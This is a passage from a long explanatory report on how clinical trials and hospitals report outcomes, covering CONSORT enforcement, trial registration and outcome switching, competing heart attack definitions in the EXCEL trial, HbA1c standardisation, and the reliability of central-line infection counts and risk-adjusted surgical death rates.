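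One dispute was about what "week 4" meant. The researchers in a hepatitis C trial had planned to report how many patients had no detectable virus four weeks after treatment ended. The *New England Journal of Medicine* maintained that this result was in the paper, but the paper gave the figure for the fourth week of a 12-week treatment. The COMPare team made errors too, and it publicly acknowledged the two it knew of among its 756 recorded discrepancies.

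CONSORT clearly defined a breach, and the team could not have written its letters without that definition. But authors can still switch outcomes if their journal doesn't enforce the rule, and readers who see that the journal endorses CONSORT may trust the paper more than they should.

### Reminders and real checks

Since Turner and colleagues' review, several teams have run randomised experiments on how to get authors to follow the checklist. Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (*Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, 2016) worked with 46 journals that endorsed CONSORT but did not require authors to submit a completed checklist. Authors revising a paper got either a checklist tailored to their kind of trial or just a tool for drawing a flow diagram. Those given the checklist reported 51% of the most important items and the others reported 47%, a difference that could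 easily be due to chance.

The team also had to exclude 127 of the 324 manuscripts, mostly because they did not describe randomised trials, although the journals were supposed to send the tool only to authors of such trials. Evidently some editors and authors could not reliably recognise a randomised trial, even at journals that endorsed a standard for them.

Reminding reviewers did not help either. Speich, Mann and colleagues emailed peer reviewers a list of ten important items that authors often report badly, and asked them to check for each (*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, 2023). The published papers adequately reported 69.3% of these items when reviewers got the email and 66.6% when they did not. In a parallel experiment with trial protocols, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%.

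A third team had better results by doing the checking itself. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 24 manuscripts at the journal *BMJ Open* to ordinary peer review or to peer review plus a check by a researcher who knew CONSORT well. The researcher looked for eight core items and sent the authors specific requests for whatever was missing, which took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript. After revision, the checked manuscripts adequately reported an average of 7.01 of the eight items, compared with 5.68 for the others. The experiment was small, and the team had to estimate scores for six manuscripts that the journal rejected before revision. Still, it suggests authors will supply missing information when someone tells them exactly what is missing.

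Journals can't rely on authors' checklists alone. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018), in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*, examined 12 trials from journals that publish these checklists. Six came with the wrong version of the checklist. Among the other six, only one paper contained everything its authors had ticked. Some authors may have misunderstood the items, but readers who trusted the checklists would still have been misled.

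CONSORT probably made trial reports more complete, and so easier to compare. There is much less evidence that it reduced flattering reporting, and COMPare found that undeclared outcome switching was still common in journals that had endorsed CONSORT.

### Naming outcomes in advance

Registration goes further than a checklist because it creates a public record that researchers can't quietly change after seeing their results. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, where researchers enter their planned primary and secondary outcomes. An international committee of medical journal editors set a 2005 deadline, after which its members would expect trials to be registered. A 2007 law extended the US requirements and authorised fines.

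*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides the most striking evidence that this worked. It examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published in 2000 or later. All of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, were in the registry before publication.

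Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some heart-related outcome other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, they could have claimed success in about half of these trials, which is close to the rate before 2000. We would expect this pattern if registration had prevented outcome switching.

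Tougher competition for newer drugs seems an unlikely explanation, because the share of trials that compared a treatment with a placebo was about the same in both periods (60% and 64%). Reduced company involvement also seems unlikely, because 23 of the 25 later trials had industry support, which would normally favour positive results. A shortage of good new drugs is possible, but nearly all of the trials tested treatments that researchers had studied before. Kaplan and Irvin found it harder to dismiss the possibility that ordinary heart care had improved so much that new treatments had less to add. The NHLBI's role may also have mattered, since it took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

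Another problem is that Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered in advance if its entry came before publication, which can be many years after a trial begins. According to their tables, 12 of the 25 later trials had started before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the registry, so those researchers can't have registered their outcomes there at the outset. They may have registered them before they saw the results, which would still have limited switching, but the study doesn't establish this. And because every trial after 2000 was registered and none before it was, the data can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around that year. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show cause and effect.

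Comparing registered and unregistered studies from the same years avoids that difficulty. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) did this in psychology, where researchers call the practice preregistration, by matching 193 preregistered studies with 193 others on similar topics. The average share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others, though it should have been lower in the preregistered studies if preregistration stopped researchers from hunting for positive results. Effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies, but the difference was not statistically significant.

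Preregistered studies did tend to be better designed. Their median sample size was 216, compared with 116 for the others, and they were more than twice as likely to include a calculation of the sample size they needed. Larger studies detect real effects more often, which could have hidden a drop in false positives, but adjusting for sample size did not change the result.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Researchers who choose to preregister may differ from those who don't, for instance by being more conscientious. The team also had to count results differently in the two groups. It counted only the results that tested hypotheses in the plan for preregistered studies, but nearly every result in the results section for the others. Minor results are less likely to be positive than the main one, so including them may have made the share of positive results in the unregistered studies look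 too low.

Earlier comparisons in psychology had found large differences, but they included registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to accept the paper before anyone knows the results. In one, which van den Akker and colleagues cite, 44% of registered reports had a positive result, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Under ordinary preregistration, journals can still prefer positive findings, and authors can still leave disappointing studies unpublished. Registered reports prevent both, which may be why they produce so many more negative results.

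Comparisons within medicine also show little difference between registered and unregistered trials. *Trial registration of abstracts from the American Society of Anesthesiologists Meetings 2010–2016* covers 1,070 trials. Results were positive in 67% of those registered in advance and 73% of the rest, a gap that could be due to chance. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin*, a study of acupuncture trials, found a significant primary outcome in 53% of registered trials, 56% of unregistered ones, and 58% of those registered before they began. Registration in general therefore doesn't seem to explain the sharp drop in positive results that Kaplan and Irvin found. That drop may have depended on the close supervision of large government trials, or on something unrelated to reporting.

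### Switching after registration

Researchers still switch outcomes after registering them. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence up to this autumn. The broadest estimate it cites comes from *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), which pooled earlier studies and found that about a third of publications differed from their registered plan on a primary outcome, and between half and three-quarters on a secondary one.

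Researchers can have good reasons for changing a plan, so a discrepancy alone does not prove bias. The direction of the changes is stronger evidence. Prieto and colleagues describe a 2009 study in which 19 of the 23 primary-outcome discrepancies that could be assessed favoured statistically significant results. A 2025 study found grounds to suspect biased reporting in 138 of 287 trials, and significant outcomes were more than three times as likely to be reported as others.

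Another study they cite found a much smaller problem. Its team looked for a protocol or registry entry for each of 600 trials and found one for 123. The team judged 110 of those 123 trials to be free of any risk of bias in reporting the primary outcome. The difference between the studies may be because the teams used different criteria, or because researchers who leave a findable record tend to be more careful. The team could not make the same judgement about the other 477 trials, so the result applies to only about a fifth of the sample.

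Stricter requirements have not visibly reduced the rate of outcome switching. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, a 2015 review, included eight studies restricted to trials published after 2007. In the median study, 38% of trials had a discrepancy on a primary outcome, which was no better than in the older literature. Registration may still have reduced switching from its original level, but that level is largely unknown because most trials before registries had no public plan to check them against.

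One problem is that many researchers register their trials late. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* examines five psychiatry journals that required registration before a trial began. Of the 181 trials subject to the rule, 21 were never registered and 61 were registered after they had started, about half of them by a year or more. Researchers who register that late may list outcomes they chose after seeing some of the data.

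Researchers can also change a trial's registry entry while the trial is under way. *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* (2025) tracks 122 drug trials through ClinicalTrials.gov. It records 87 changes to primary outcomes between the first and last versions of the entries, but only nine between the last version and the published paper. The registry keeps the old versions, but readers who didn't know to look for them, and compared the papers only with the latest entries, would have missed about nine-tenths of the changes. Many of these changes may have been sensible adjustments in a fast-moving pandemic.

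*Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* (2026) found that only 13 of 94 trials of exercise after knee replacement had been registered in advance, and only four of those 13 reported a single primary outcome that matched an unaltered registry entry. The registered trials described their methods more fully. For example, 92% explained how they had calculated their sample size, compared with 48% of unregistered trials. But they were also larger and more often involved several hospitals, so their researchers may have had more resources.

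*An investigation of discrepancies in outcome reporting and selective reporting bias* examines studies that track an outcome over time to see whether it changes after a new health policy or programme. Of 42 such studies with a protocol, 31 departed from it on at least one outcome. The researchers gave a reason for only 56 of the 202 affected outcomes, and never explained why they had promoted an outcome to primary or demoted it.

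Registration has more clearly helped outsiders detect misreporting than reduced it. It also does little to make trials consistent, because two teams studying the same disease can register different outcomes, or define the same outcome differently, and both follow their plans exactly. How well it prevents flattering reporting depends on whether someone compares the paper with the registered plan before publication, when the authors can still correct the paper.

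Few journals have systematically compared manuscripts with their registrations. In *Discrepancy review* (2022), researchers supplied two journals with reviewers who did only this. They checked 21 manuscripts, and the manuscripts' authors acted on most of the reviewers' comments. This feasibility study had no control group, so it can't show how much outcome switching such reviewers would prevent, but neither the editors nor the authors objected to a full trial.

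## What happens when specialists share a word but not its definition?

Researchers have detected outcome switching by comparing papers with their registered plans, but this works only if both define the outcome in the same way. If a trial's plan and paper both named heart attacks as the outcome, they would seem to match even if the definition of a heart attack had changed between them. This can matter a great deal in heart medicine, which has a standard list of diagnosis codes and several expert definitions of a heart attack.

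### One code list, 21 definitions

Many researchers study heart disease with the National Inpatient Sample, a US database of hospital stays. For years, hospitals recorded its diagnoses using ICD-9-CM, a standard list of numbered codes. *Coding Variation and Adherence to Methodological Standards in Cardiac Research* (Ostrominski, Amione-Guerra and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 445 heart studies that used this database. The 123 studies that listed their codes for heart attacks used 21 different combinations. Studies used 37 combinations for heart failure. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, has only one code, but researchers still defined it in five ways, some of which included atrial flutter, a related condition.

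ICD-9-CM defines each code, but researchers have to decide which codes make up the event they want to count. The codes for a heart attack all begin with 410, and the last digit shows whether the patient was in hospital for the first treatment of the attack or for later care. A researcher counting new heart attacks should leave out the later stays, while one measuring how many hospital beds heart attacks fill should include them. Both could accurately describe their results as "hospital stays for heart attack".

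Ostrominski and colleagues tested how much the choice mattered by applying the most common definitions to the records for 2008 to 2012. Four definitions gave the same total, 978,724 stays with a heart attack as the main diagnosis, because they were different ways of writing the same group of codes. These four accounted for about 70% of the heart attack definitions in the studies, so the number 21 exaggerates the practical disagreement. A definition that included only first treatments gave 884,041 stays, about 10% fewer.

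The differences were much larger for heart attacks recorded as a secondary diagnosis, when the patient was in hospital mainly for something else. One definition included the code group for unstable angina, in which the heart is short of blood but the patient has not had a heart attack. Another left out one of the main types of heart attack. The first gave 4.7 times as many cases as the second. Heart attacks also appeared to become less common over the five years under the second definition, but not under the others.

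Some of the variation came from mistakes. In 39 of the 445 studies, researchers included codes that did not fit the condition they named, such as a code for viral pneumonia in a definition of heart failure. But researchers who looked for guidance would have found several conflicting lists of codes from the database's managers, studies that had checked codes against medical records, and groups that measure the quality of care. Hospitals' coding can also change when payment depends on it, but these researchers all started from the same records. Ostrominski and colleagues did not examine whether anyone chose a definition because it gave a better result.

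### Heart attacks caused by heart procedures

A diagnosis code records a decision that someone at the hospital has already made. In a clinical trial, the researchers have to decide for themselves whether a patient had a heart attack, which is especially hard just after a heart procedure.

Doctors can treat a narrowed heart artery with a stent, a small tube that holds it open, or with bypass surgery, which uses another blood vessel to carry blood around the narrowing. Either procedure can injure heart muscle, which then leaks proteins into the blood. According to Stone's *How should procedure-related myocardial infarction be defined, and does it matter?*, modern tests for one of these proteins, troponin, can detect some damage after 80% or more of procedures. Few doctors would say that 80% of their patients had a heart attack, so they need a rule for how much damage counts as one.

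Two rules are widely used. One comes from the Society for Cardiovascular Angiography and Interventions (SCAI), an American society of cardiologists who insert stents. The other is the Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction, which several American, European and international heart organisations developed together. The table gives the main requirements for patients whose blood levels were normal before the procedure.

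| | SCAI definition | Universal definition (third and fourth versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred blood test | CK-MB, another heart protein | Troponin |
| Is a blood test enough? | Yes, at 10 times the upper limit of normal | No |
| Lower threshold with other evidence | 5 times the limit, plus specific changes on a heart tracing | None |
| Threshold when other evidence is compulsory | Does not apply | More than 5 times the limit after a stent or 10 times after bypass, plus evidence from a tracing, scan or X-ray of the arteries |

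Troponin rises much more than CK-MB after the same injury, so the thresholds differ more than they appear to. If CK-MB results are unavailable, the SCAI definition allows troponin but raises the threshold from 10 times the upper limit of normal to 70 times.

*The prognostic impact of prevailing definitions of periprocedural myocardial infarction* (Swinnen, Kawczynski and colleagues, 2025) combined ten studies of bypass surgery with 21,203 patients. The share of patients counted as having a heart attack caused by the procedure was 17.5% under the SCAI definition and 3.2% under the Universal definition.

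Surgeons handle the heart directly and often stop it while a machine does its work, which can release proteins without blocking an artery. A large enough rise in these proteins counts as a heart attack under the SCAI definition, but the Universal definition also requires other evidence. Inserting a stent causes much less of this general injury. Swinnen and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of stent patients in which the order was reversed: 2.1% had a heart attack under the SCAI definition and 6.9% under the Universal one. The Universal definition's lower threshold probably matters more here, because a small blocked branch can produce a modest rise in troponin and visible signs of damage.

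One way to judge the definitions is to compare death rates among the patients they identify. After bypass surgery, patients with a heart attack under the Universal definition died at 2.54 times the rate of other patients, compared with 1.60 times under the SCAI definition. The lower SCAI ratio would make sense if that group includes many people whose protein levels rose harmlessly. But the difference between the two ratios was not statistically significant, and not every study applied both definitions, so some of the gap may reflect differences between patients. Many of the studies also used CK-MB instead of troponin, the preferred marker under the Universal definition.

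Even a single definition can give different results if it permits two blood tests. Swinnen and colleagues describe a study of stent patients at one hospital, in which those who had a heart attack under the SCAI definition died at 4.27 times the rate of those who did not when doctors measured CK-MB, and at 2.04 times the rate when they measured troponin. Both estimates were very uncertain, and the second was compatible with no extra risk.

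### The EXCEL trial

The SCAI definition gives a higher count of heart attacks after surgery, and the Universal definition gives a higher count after stents, so the choice between them can affect which treatment looks better. This led to a public dispute over EXCEL, a trial that randomly assigned 1,905 patients with a narrowed left main coronary artery to stents or bypass surgery. Abbott, which made the stents, paid for the trial.

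The main outcome was the share of patients who died or had a stroke or heart attack within three years. It was 15.4% with stents and 14.7% with surgery, and the investigators concluded that stents were not worse than surgery by more than an acceptable margin.

EXCEL used its own definition of a heart attack caused by the procedure. Like the SCAI definition, it relied on CK-MB, set the same threshold for both treatments and accepted a large rise without other evidence. People on both sides called it the SCAI definition, and SCAI described it as based on the SCAI definition. The EXCEL leadership (2019) replied that the trial's definition came first and was different. Ferrante, Guedeney and colleagues (2022) report one difference in *Mechanisms and Definitions of Periprocedural Myocardial Infarction*. EXCEL accepted scans and X-rays of the arteries as supporting evidence for a smaller rise,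 while the SCAI definition accepts only changes on the heart tracing.

Researchers later re-scored EXCEL and SYNTAX, an earlier trial that also compared stents with surgery. Ferrante and colleagues give the share of patients in each group who had a heart attack caused by the procedure.

| Trial | Definition | Stents | Bypass surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXCEL | The trial's own | 3.6% | 6.1% |
| EXCEL | Universal | 4.0% | 2.2% |
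| SYNTAX | The trial's own | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| SYNTAX | Universal | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| SYNTAX | SCAI | 5.7% | 16.5% |

These comparisons are more convincing than the pooled figures because each trial's rows cover the same patients. In EXCEL, changing the definition turned an advantage for stents of about 2.4 percentage points into an advantage for surgery of 1.8 points. To reach the trial's main conclusion, the investigators had to rule out a disadvantage for stents of more than 4.2 points, and the upper limit of their estimate was 4.0. Roughly two or three more heart attacks in the stent group, among patients who had not already died or had a stroke or another heart attack, could have pushed that limit above 4.2.

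In December 2019 the BBC programme *Newsnight* reported that it had seen unpublished data from the EXCEL trial in which patients with stents had 80% more heart attacks, under the Universal definition, than those who had surgery. MDedge's *Is the tide turning on the ‘grubby’ affair of EXCEL* reports that the BBC also recalculated the main outcome, and that the result then favoured surgery. The European surgeons' association withdrew its support for the guidelines on left main disease that it had written with the European Society of Cardiology. It said in a statement that some results "appear to have been concealed" (Cardiac Interventions Today, *EACTS Withdraws Support of Left Main Chapter of European Guidelines*, 2019). The cardiologists' society stood by the guidelines, saying they rested on more than EXCEL.

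The most prominent critic was David Taggart, a surgeon who had chaired the trial's surgical committee and removed his name from the paper on its five-year results. In *Response by David Taggart, MD, PhD to the EXCEL Statement* (2020), he agreed that the investigators had chosen the new definition together, but said the protocol had committed them to reporting results under both definitions. In his view, publishing only one amounted to changing the definition. Two other surgeons, quoted in Cleveland Clinic's *Final EXCEL Results on Revascularization Choice in Left Main Disease*, argued that the trial's definition had doubled the blood-test threshold for stents without raising it for surgery.

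The EXCEL leadership answered that the definition had never changed and that everyone, including Taggart, had agreed to it. They wanted a single threshold that earlier research had linked to later deaths. They also wanted to avoid relying on symptoms and scans, because doctors can't easily assess chest pain just after chest surgery and rarely X-ray the arteries afterwards. The leadership added that a similar definition in SYNTAX had never attracted objections. But Ferrante and colleagues list SYNTAX as requiring changes on the heart tracing as well as a rise in blood proteins. Under the SCAI definition, SYNTAX's rates more than doubled for stents and rose almost sevenfold for surgery.

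The leadership explained the missing results by saying that the Universal definition was one of about 35 secondary outcomes and needed troponin, which hospitals had measured in only a minority of patients. They said that using troponin for some patients and CK-MB for others would be scientifically unsound, and that the leaked figures were inaccurate. Taggart pointed out that the version of the Universal definition in force when the trial began allowed CK-MB if troponin was unavailable, and that most patients had CK-MB results.

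The investigators published the missing analysis in 2020, as they had promised, using troponin for the 49.5% of patients with troponin measurements and CK-MB for the rest. They found rates of 4.0% and 2.2%, the first about 80% higher than the second, as the BBC had reported. This supports the critics' claim about what the data contained, but it does not show why the investigators left the analysis out of the earlier papers. Under the standard Goldacre and colleagues applied to other trials, omitting a planned secondary outcome without saying so is a discrepancy, whatever the reason.

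The 2020 analysis gave some support to each side's preferred definition. Under the trial's own definition, patients who had a heart attack caused by the procedure later died of heart disease at about twice the rate of those who didn't, and the added risk was similar for stents and surgery. This is what the investigators had wanted from a common threshold. Under the Universal definition, the death rate was about 12 times as high for surgical patients who had such a heart attack, but hardly higher for stent patients who did. So the extra heart attacks it found after stents may have mattered little, as the investigators had predicted, while the ones it found after surgery were serious. However, only 20 surgical patients had a heart attack under this definition, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 29.

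Stone, who led the trial, called the choice of definition a "make or break" decision for a study. In 2020 he wrote that a more sensitive definition might have led to markedly different conclusions.

The two sides also disagreed about deaths. A common definition of a heart attack would not have resolved this disagreement, because counting deaths doesn't depend on a blood-test threshold. After five years, 13.0% of stent patients and 9.9% of surgical patients had died. Taggart thought the paper should have given this difference much more prominence. The investigators replied that the trial was too small to settle the question and that the extra deaths were mostly from causes such as cancer and infection.

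Another trial, NOBLE, avoided the problem by leaving out heart attacks caused by the procedure. *NOBLE and EXCEL* (Al Kindi, Samaan and Hosny, 2018) reports that 28% of NOBLE's stent patients and 18% of its surgical patients had one of the trial's main outcomes within five years, a clear advantage for surgery. Leaving out those heart attacks can't explain all of the contrast with EXCEL, because NOBLE also counted repeat procedures, which are more common after stents, and used a different stent. An independent group later pooled the individual patient records from EXCEL, NOBLE and two other trials. *Invasive Treatment of Left Main Coronary Artery Disease* (Kirov, Caldonazo and Doenst, 2024) reports that the group found no difference in deaths after five years, but that surgical patients had fewer heart attacks unrelated to the procedure. Stone notes that researchers already largely agree on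 how to define those heart attacks.

### Re-scoring stent thrombosis

Researchers had more success agreeing on a definition of stent thrombosis, a rare but often fatal blood clot that forms in a stent and can block the artery. By 2006 many doctors were using stents coated with a drug that keeps the artery from narrowing again. Two analyses presented at a conference in Barcelona that year linked these stents to more deaths than bare metal ones, and doctors began to worry about clots forming long after the procedure (Buchanan, Basavarajaiah and Chieffo, 2012, *Stent Thrombosis*). Earlier trials had defined these clots in different ways.

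In 2007 the Academic Research Consortium, which set out to standardise the definition of a stent clot, proposed three levels of certainty. A clot was "definite" if doctors saw it on an X-ray of the artery or at autopsy. It was "probable" if the patient died without explanation within 30 days, or had a heart attack in the area the stent supplied. It was "possible" if the patient died without explanation after 30 days. The consortium also classified clots by when they occurred, and called those after more than a year "very late".

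The new definition included clots that the earlier trials had left out. Those trials had generally stopped counting a patient's clots once the patient needed another procedure at the same place in the artery. Patients with bare metal stents needed repeat procedures more often, so the trials missed more of their clots.

In 2007, two groups published analyses in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of the same four trials, which compared the sirolimus-coated stent with bare-metal stents. Under the trials' original definitions, 1.2% of patients with the coated stent had a clot within four years, compared with 0.6% of those with a bare-metal stent. Mauri and colleagues re-scored the trials, counting definite and probable clots under the consortium's definition, and found rates of 1.5% for the coated stent and 1.7% for bare metal. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the coated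 stent no longer appeared to have twice the risk.

Concern about very late clots remained after the re-scoring. After the first year, 0.9% of patients with the coated stent had a definite or probable clot, compared with 0.4% of those with the bare-metal stent. The common definition made the comparison fairer, but the trials had too few patients to show whether this difference was real.

### How laboratories came to agree on HbA1c

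Laboratories that reported HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, once did not all measure the same thing. The test is meant to measure how much of the haemoglobin in red blood cells has glucose attached, which reflects a person's average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. In 1993 a large North American trial, the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, showed that lowering HbA1c protected patients' eyes, kidneys and nerves. Doctors wanted to use its results to set targets, but laboratories used many different methods, some of which also measured other forms of haemoglobin, so a local result of 7% did not necessarily mean the same as 7% in the trial.

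The National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program began in 1996 to make laboratories' results comparable with those of the trial. Its reference laboratories and test manufacturers measured the same blood samples, and the programme certified tests whose results were close enough. The College of American Pathologists separately ran proficiency tests, sending blood samples to ordinary laboratories and comparing their results.

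Little, Rohlfing and colleagues reviewed the programme's first five years in 2001. In the College's 1993 survey, only half of the laboratories reported their results as HbA1c or an equivalent, but by 2000, 90% did. By then, the standard deviation between laboratories was less than 5% of the average result for most certified methods. If the average was 7%, about two-thirds of laboratories would report between roughly 6.65% and 7.35%. The College later tightened its own limits for passing a laboratory, from within 15% of the reference value in 2007 to within 6% by the mid-2010s. For blood with a reference value of 7%, the permitted range shrank from about 5.9–8.1% to 6.6–7.4%.

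Laboratories reached much of this agreement before they had an exact chemical definition of what they were measuring. In the early 2000s, an international federation of clinical chemists defined HbA1c as haemoglobin with glucose attached at one particular point, and developed a reference method that measured only that. Blood that measured 7.0% on the American scale measured about 5.3% with the new method, because the older method had also picked up other substances. The agreed numbers had been too high, but they were still useful to doctors because the trial had linked the American scale to patients' health. The two reference networks worked out an equation to convert between the scales.

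The better definition could not have produced agreement by itself, since a laboratory can know what it should measure and still have a badly calibrated machine. It needs samples with known values to find the error, and regular tests to catch new errors. Laboratories also had little reason to prefer high or low results, so their success is better evidence about how to reduce inconsistent reporting than about how to reduce flattering reporting. Researchers who define heart attacks after surgery have a harder task, because they have no equivalent of a blood sample with a known value to show which definition is right.

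## Do shared definitions hold when hospitals are ranked or paid by them?

Unlike a laboratory reporting HbA1c, a hospital gains by reporting better results, because the public compares hospitals on their infections and deaths and insurers may pay according to these figures. Hospital statistics therefore show how well a shared definition works when the people who apply it have a stake in the result.

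### Counting infections from central lines

A central line is a thin tube that ends in or near the heart, or in one of the large blood vessels. Staff use it to give drugs and fluids, take blood or monitor the circulation. Bacteria can enter the blood along the line, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates that US hospitals still have about 18,100 such infections a year. Hospitals report them to CDC's National Healthcare Safety Network, and many states publish the rates. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, requires the reports under its hospital payment rules. According to CDC, the requirement has covered all cancer wards since January 2026.

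Every hospital has to use the same definition, from CDC's *Bloodstream Infection Event* (2026), a chapter of more than 40 pages. An infection preventionist, a hospital specialist in tracking and preventing infections, usually applies it, starting from a positive blood test and working through three steps.

1. **The organism.** If the laboratory finds a recognised pathogen, one positive sample is enough. A common skin bacterium may have got into the sample by accident, so the preventionist needs to see it in two separately drawn samples, along with a fever above 38°C, chills or low blood pressure.
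2. **The line.** It must have been in place for more than two consecutive calendar days since staff first used it during that hospital stay. It must also have been there on the day of the infection or the day before.
3. **The source.** The infection must not have spread from somewhere else in the body, such as the lungs or the urinary tract.

There are also exclusions, some very specific. An infection is excluded from the hospital's count only if the notes state that someone saw or suspected the patient injecting something into the line. Biting or picking at the line is not enough.

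The third step leaves the most room for judgement. According to CDC's *FAQs*, the preventionist can attribute the infection to another source only if the patient fully meets CDC's separate definition of that other infection, such as pneumonia, and the case fits one of two permitted scenarios. A doctor's opinion that the infection began in the lungs is not enough. The preventionist must judge this from notes, scans and laboratory cultures, which may be ambiguous. Each infection that the preventionist attributes to another source lowers the hospital's count.

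### How often reviewers agree

Even trained colleagues often disagree. *Implementing an Internal CLABSI Validation Program* (DiBiase, Teal and colleagues, 2024) describes a test at the University of North Carolina's hospitals in which two more preventionists classified each of 64 randomly chosen positive blood cultures. Both agreed with the original reviewer in 65.6% of cases. Disagreements were most often about whether the infection had come from another part of the body. Others were about a rule that treats new bacteria found within 14 days as part of the first infection. The reviewers worked for the same organisation and had little to gain from either answer in this exercise, so much of the disagreement was probably honest.

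The national guidance *Strategies to prevent central line-associated bloodstream infections in acute-care hospitals* (Buetti, Marschall and colleagues, 2022) describes agreement between reviewers as "lower than expected" and warns that this may make public reports less reliable.

Reviewers could also agree on every case and still count the wrong infections. *A comparison of National Healthcare Safety Network surveillance definitions to physician review* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2023) examined 147 bloodstream infections that began at one hospital in patients with an eligible line. At least two preventionists applied the definition to each case and emailed the Network about difficult ones. Doctors then read the records independently and judged where each infection had come from.

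| | Doctors blamed the line | Doctors blamed something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition blamed the line | 50 | 13 | 63 |
| Definition blamed something else | 20 | 64 | 84 |
| Total | 70 | 77 | 147 |

The definition gave 63 line infections and the doctors found 70, but the two methods disagreed about 33 infections (22%). The totals were close only because the definition missed 20 cases and added 13 others, so most of the differences cancelled out. Six of the 20 missed cases were attributed to pneumonia on the evidence of a chest scan alone, although heart failure can also make a scan look abnormal. Many of the 13 extra cases were infections that doctors traced to the abdomen, lungs or urinary tract without having all the evidence that CDC requires.

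The differences might not cancel out elsewhere. A hospital that treats many patients with abdominal disease could get too high a count even if its staff applied every rule correctly. The doctors' opinions are not a perfect standard either, but the first two doctors to review each case agreed 94% of the time.

### When outsiders checked the reports

Connecticut required its 30 acute care hospitals to report central-line infections from January 2008. Backman, Melchreit and Rodriguez (2010), in *Validation of the surveillance and reporting of central line-associated bloodstream infection data*, checked the reports for the last three months of that year. Without knowing which cases the hospitals had reported, a state nurse reviewed the records of intensive care patients with positive blood tests. The nurse found 48 infections that met the definition. The hospitals had reported 23 of these, along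 with four cases that did not meet it. The infection rate per 1,000 days that patients had a line in place was 3.51 by the state's count and 1.97 by the hospitals' count.

Backman and colleagues discussed the discrepancies with hospital staff and concluded that most came from misreading the definition. The most common mistake was attributing an infection to another part of the body without the evidence that CDC requires. In half of the hospitals, an infectious disease specialist with no training in the definition made the final decision. Hospitals that had used the national system for years still accounted for 40% of the missed cases. The reviewers found no explanation beyond a lapse for four of the 25 missed infections.

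Confusion explains why the hospitals made mistakes, but it explains less clearly why 25 of the mistakes favoured the hospital and only four counted against it. The imbalance may have innocent causes. A hospital that doesn't look for an infection can miss it, but is unlikely to report a false one for that reason. Doctors may also attribute infections to another source more readily than the definition allows. But people may lean towards the answer their employer would prefer in ambiguous cases, even without meaning to, and interviewing them can't rule this out.

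Undercounting would do less harm if every hospital undercounted to the same degree, because the rankings would still be right. Lin, Hota and colleagues tested whether this was so in 20 intensive care units at four medical centres (*Quality of Traditional Surveillance for Public Reporting of Nosocomial Bloodstream Infection Rates*, 2010). They compared the rates found by infection preventionists, who did not know they were in a study, with those from a computer program that applied an adapted version of the CDC definition. The preventionists' median rate was 3.3 infections per 1,000 line-days, and the program's was 9.0.

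The computer applied the same rules everywhere, but its count was not necessarily closer to the truth, because a program can miss things a person would find in a doctor's notes. The preventionists evidently did not apply the same rules everywhere. At one centre their rates and the computer's rose and fell together closely (a correlation of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match), while at another the two were almost unrelated (0.10). The centre with the lowest rate by the preventionists' count, 2.4, had the highest by the computer's, 12.6. A patient who chose that centre for its low rate might have picked the worst of the four.

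Neither study shows that hospitals cheated. If hospitals were protecting their rankings by attributing line infections to other sources, reported infections from other sources should have risen where reported line infections fell. Researchers looked for this pattern in Pennsylvania, where hospitals had to report both kinds. Across 975 wards and units in 165 hospitals between 2008 and 2010, the change in one rate was unrelated to the change in the other (a correlation of −0.01), so it is unlikely that many hospitals began reclassifying infections during those two years. The test would not detect a bias that stayed the same throughout, or infections that hospitals did not report at all.

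### Adjusted death rates for bypass surgery

In 1989 New York became the first US state to require public reporting of heart surgery results (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026, *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*). A death is much easier to identify than the source of an infection, but surgeons who accept sicker patients will have more deaths, so a fair comparison has to allow for risk.

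To do this, the state uses a statistical model to predict each patient's chance of dying from age, other illnesses and similar risk factors. The sum of these chances is the number of deaths to expect. *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* gives the formula for a surgeon's risk-adjusted death rate:

adjusted rate = (observed death rate ÷ expected death rate) × statewide death rate

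Suppose a surgeon performs 200 bypass operations and six patients die, in a state where the death rate is 3%. A risk model at first predicts five deaths. The surgeon's office then starts recording lung disease more thoroughly and adds it to 50 patients' records. If this raises the predicted risk for each of them from 2% to 4%, the predicted number of deaths rises to six.

| | Original records | With more lung disease recorded |
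|---|---|---|
| Observed deaths | 6 of 200 (3%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| Expected deaths | 5 of 200 (2.5%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| Adjusted death rate | 3 ÷ 2.5 × 3% = 3.6% | 3 ÷ 3 × 3% = 3.0% |

The surgeon's rating has gone from worse than average to average, although the same six patients died. The rating would change in the same way whether or not the 50 patients really had lung disease.

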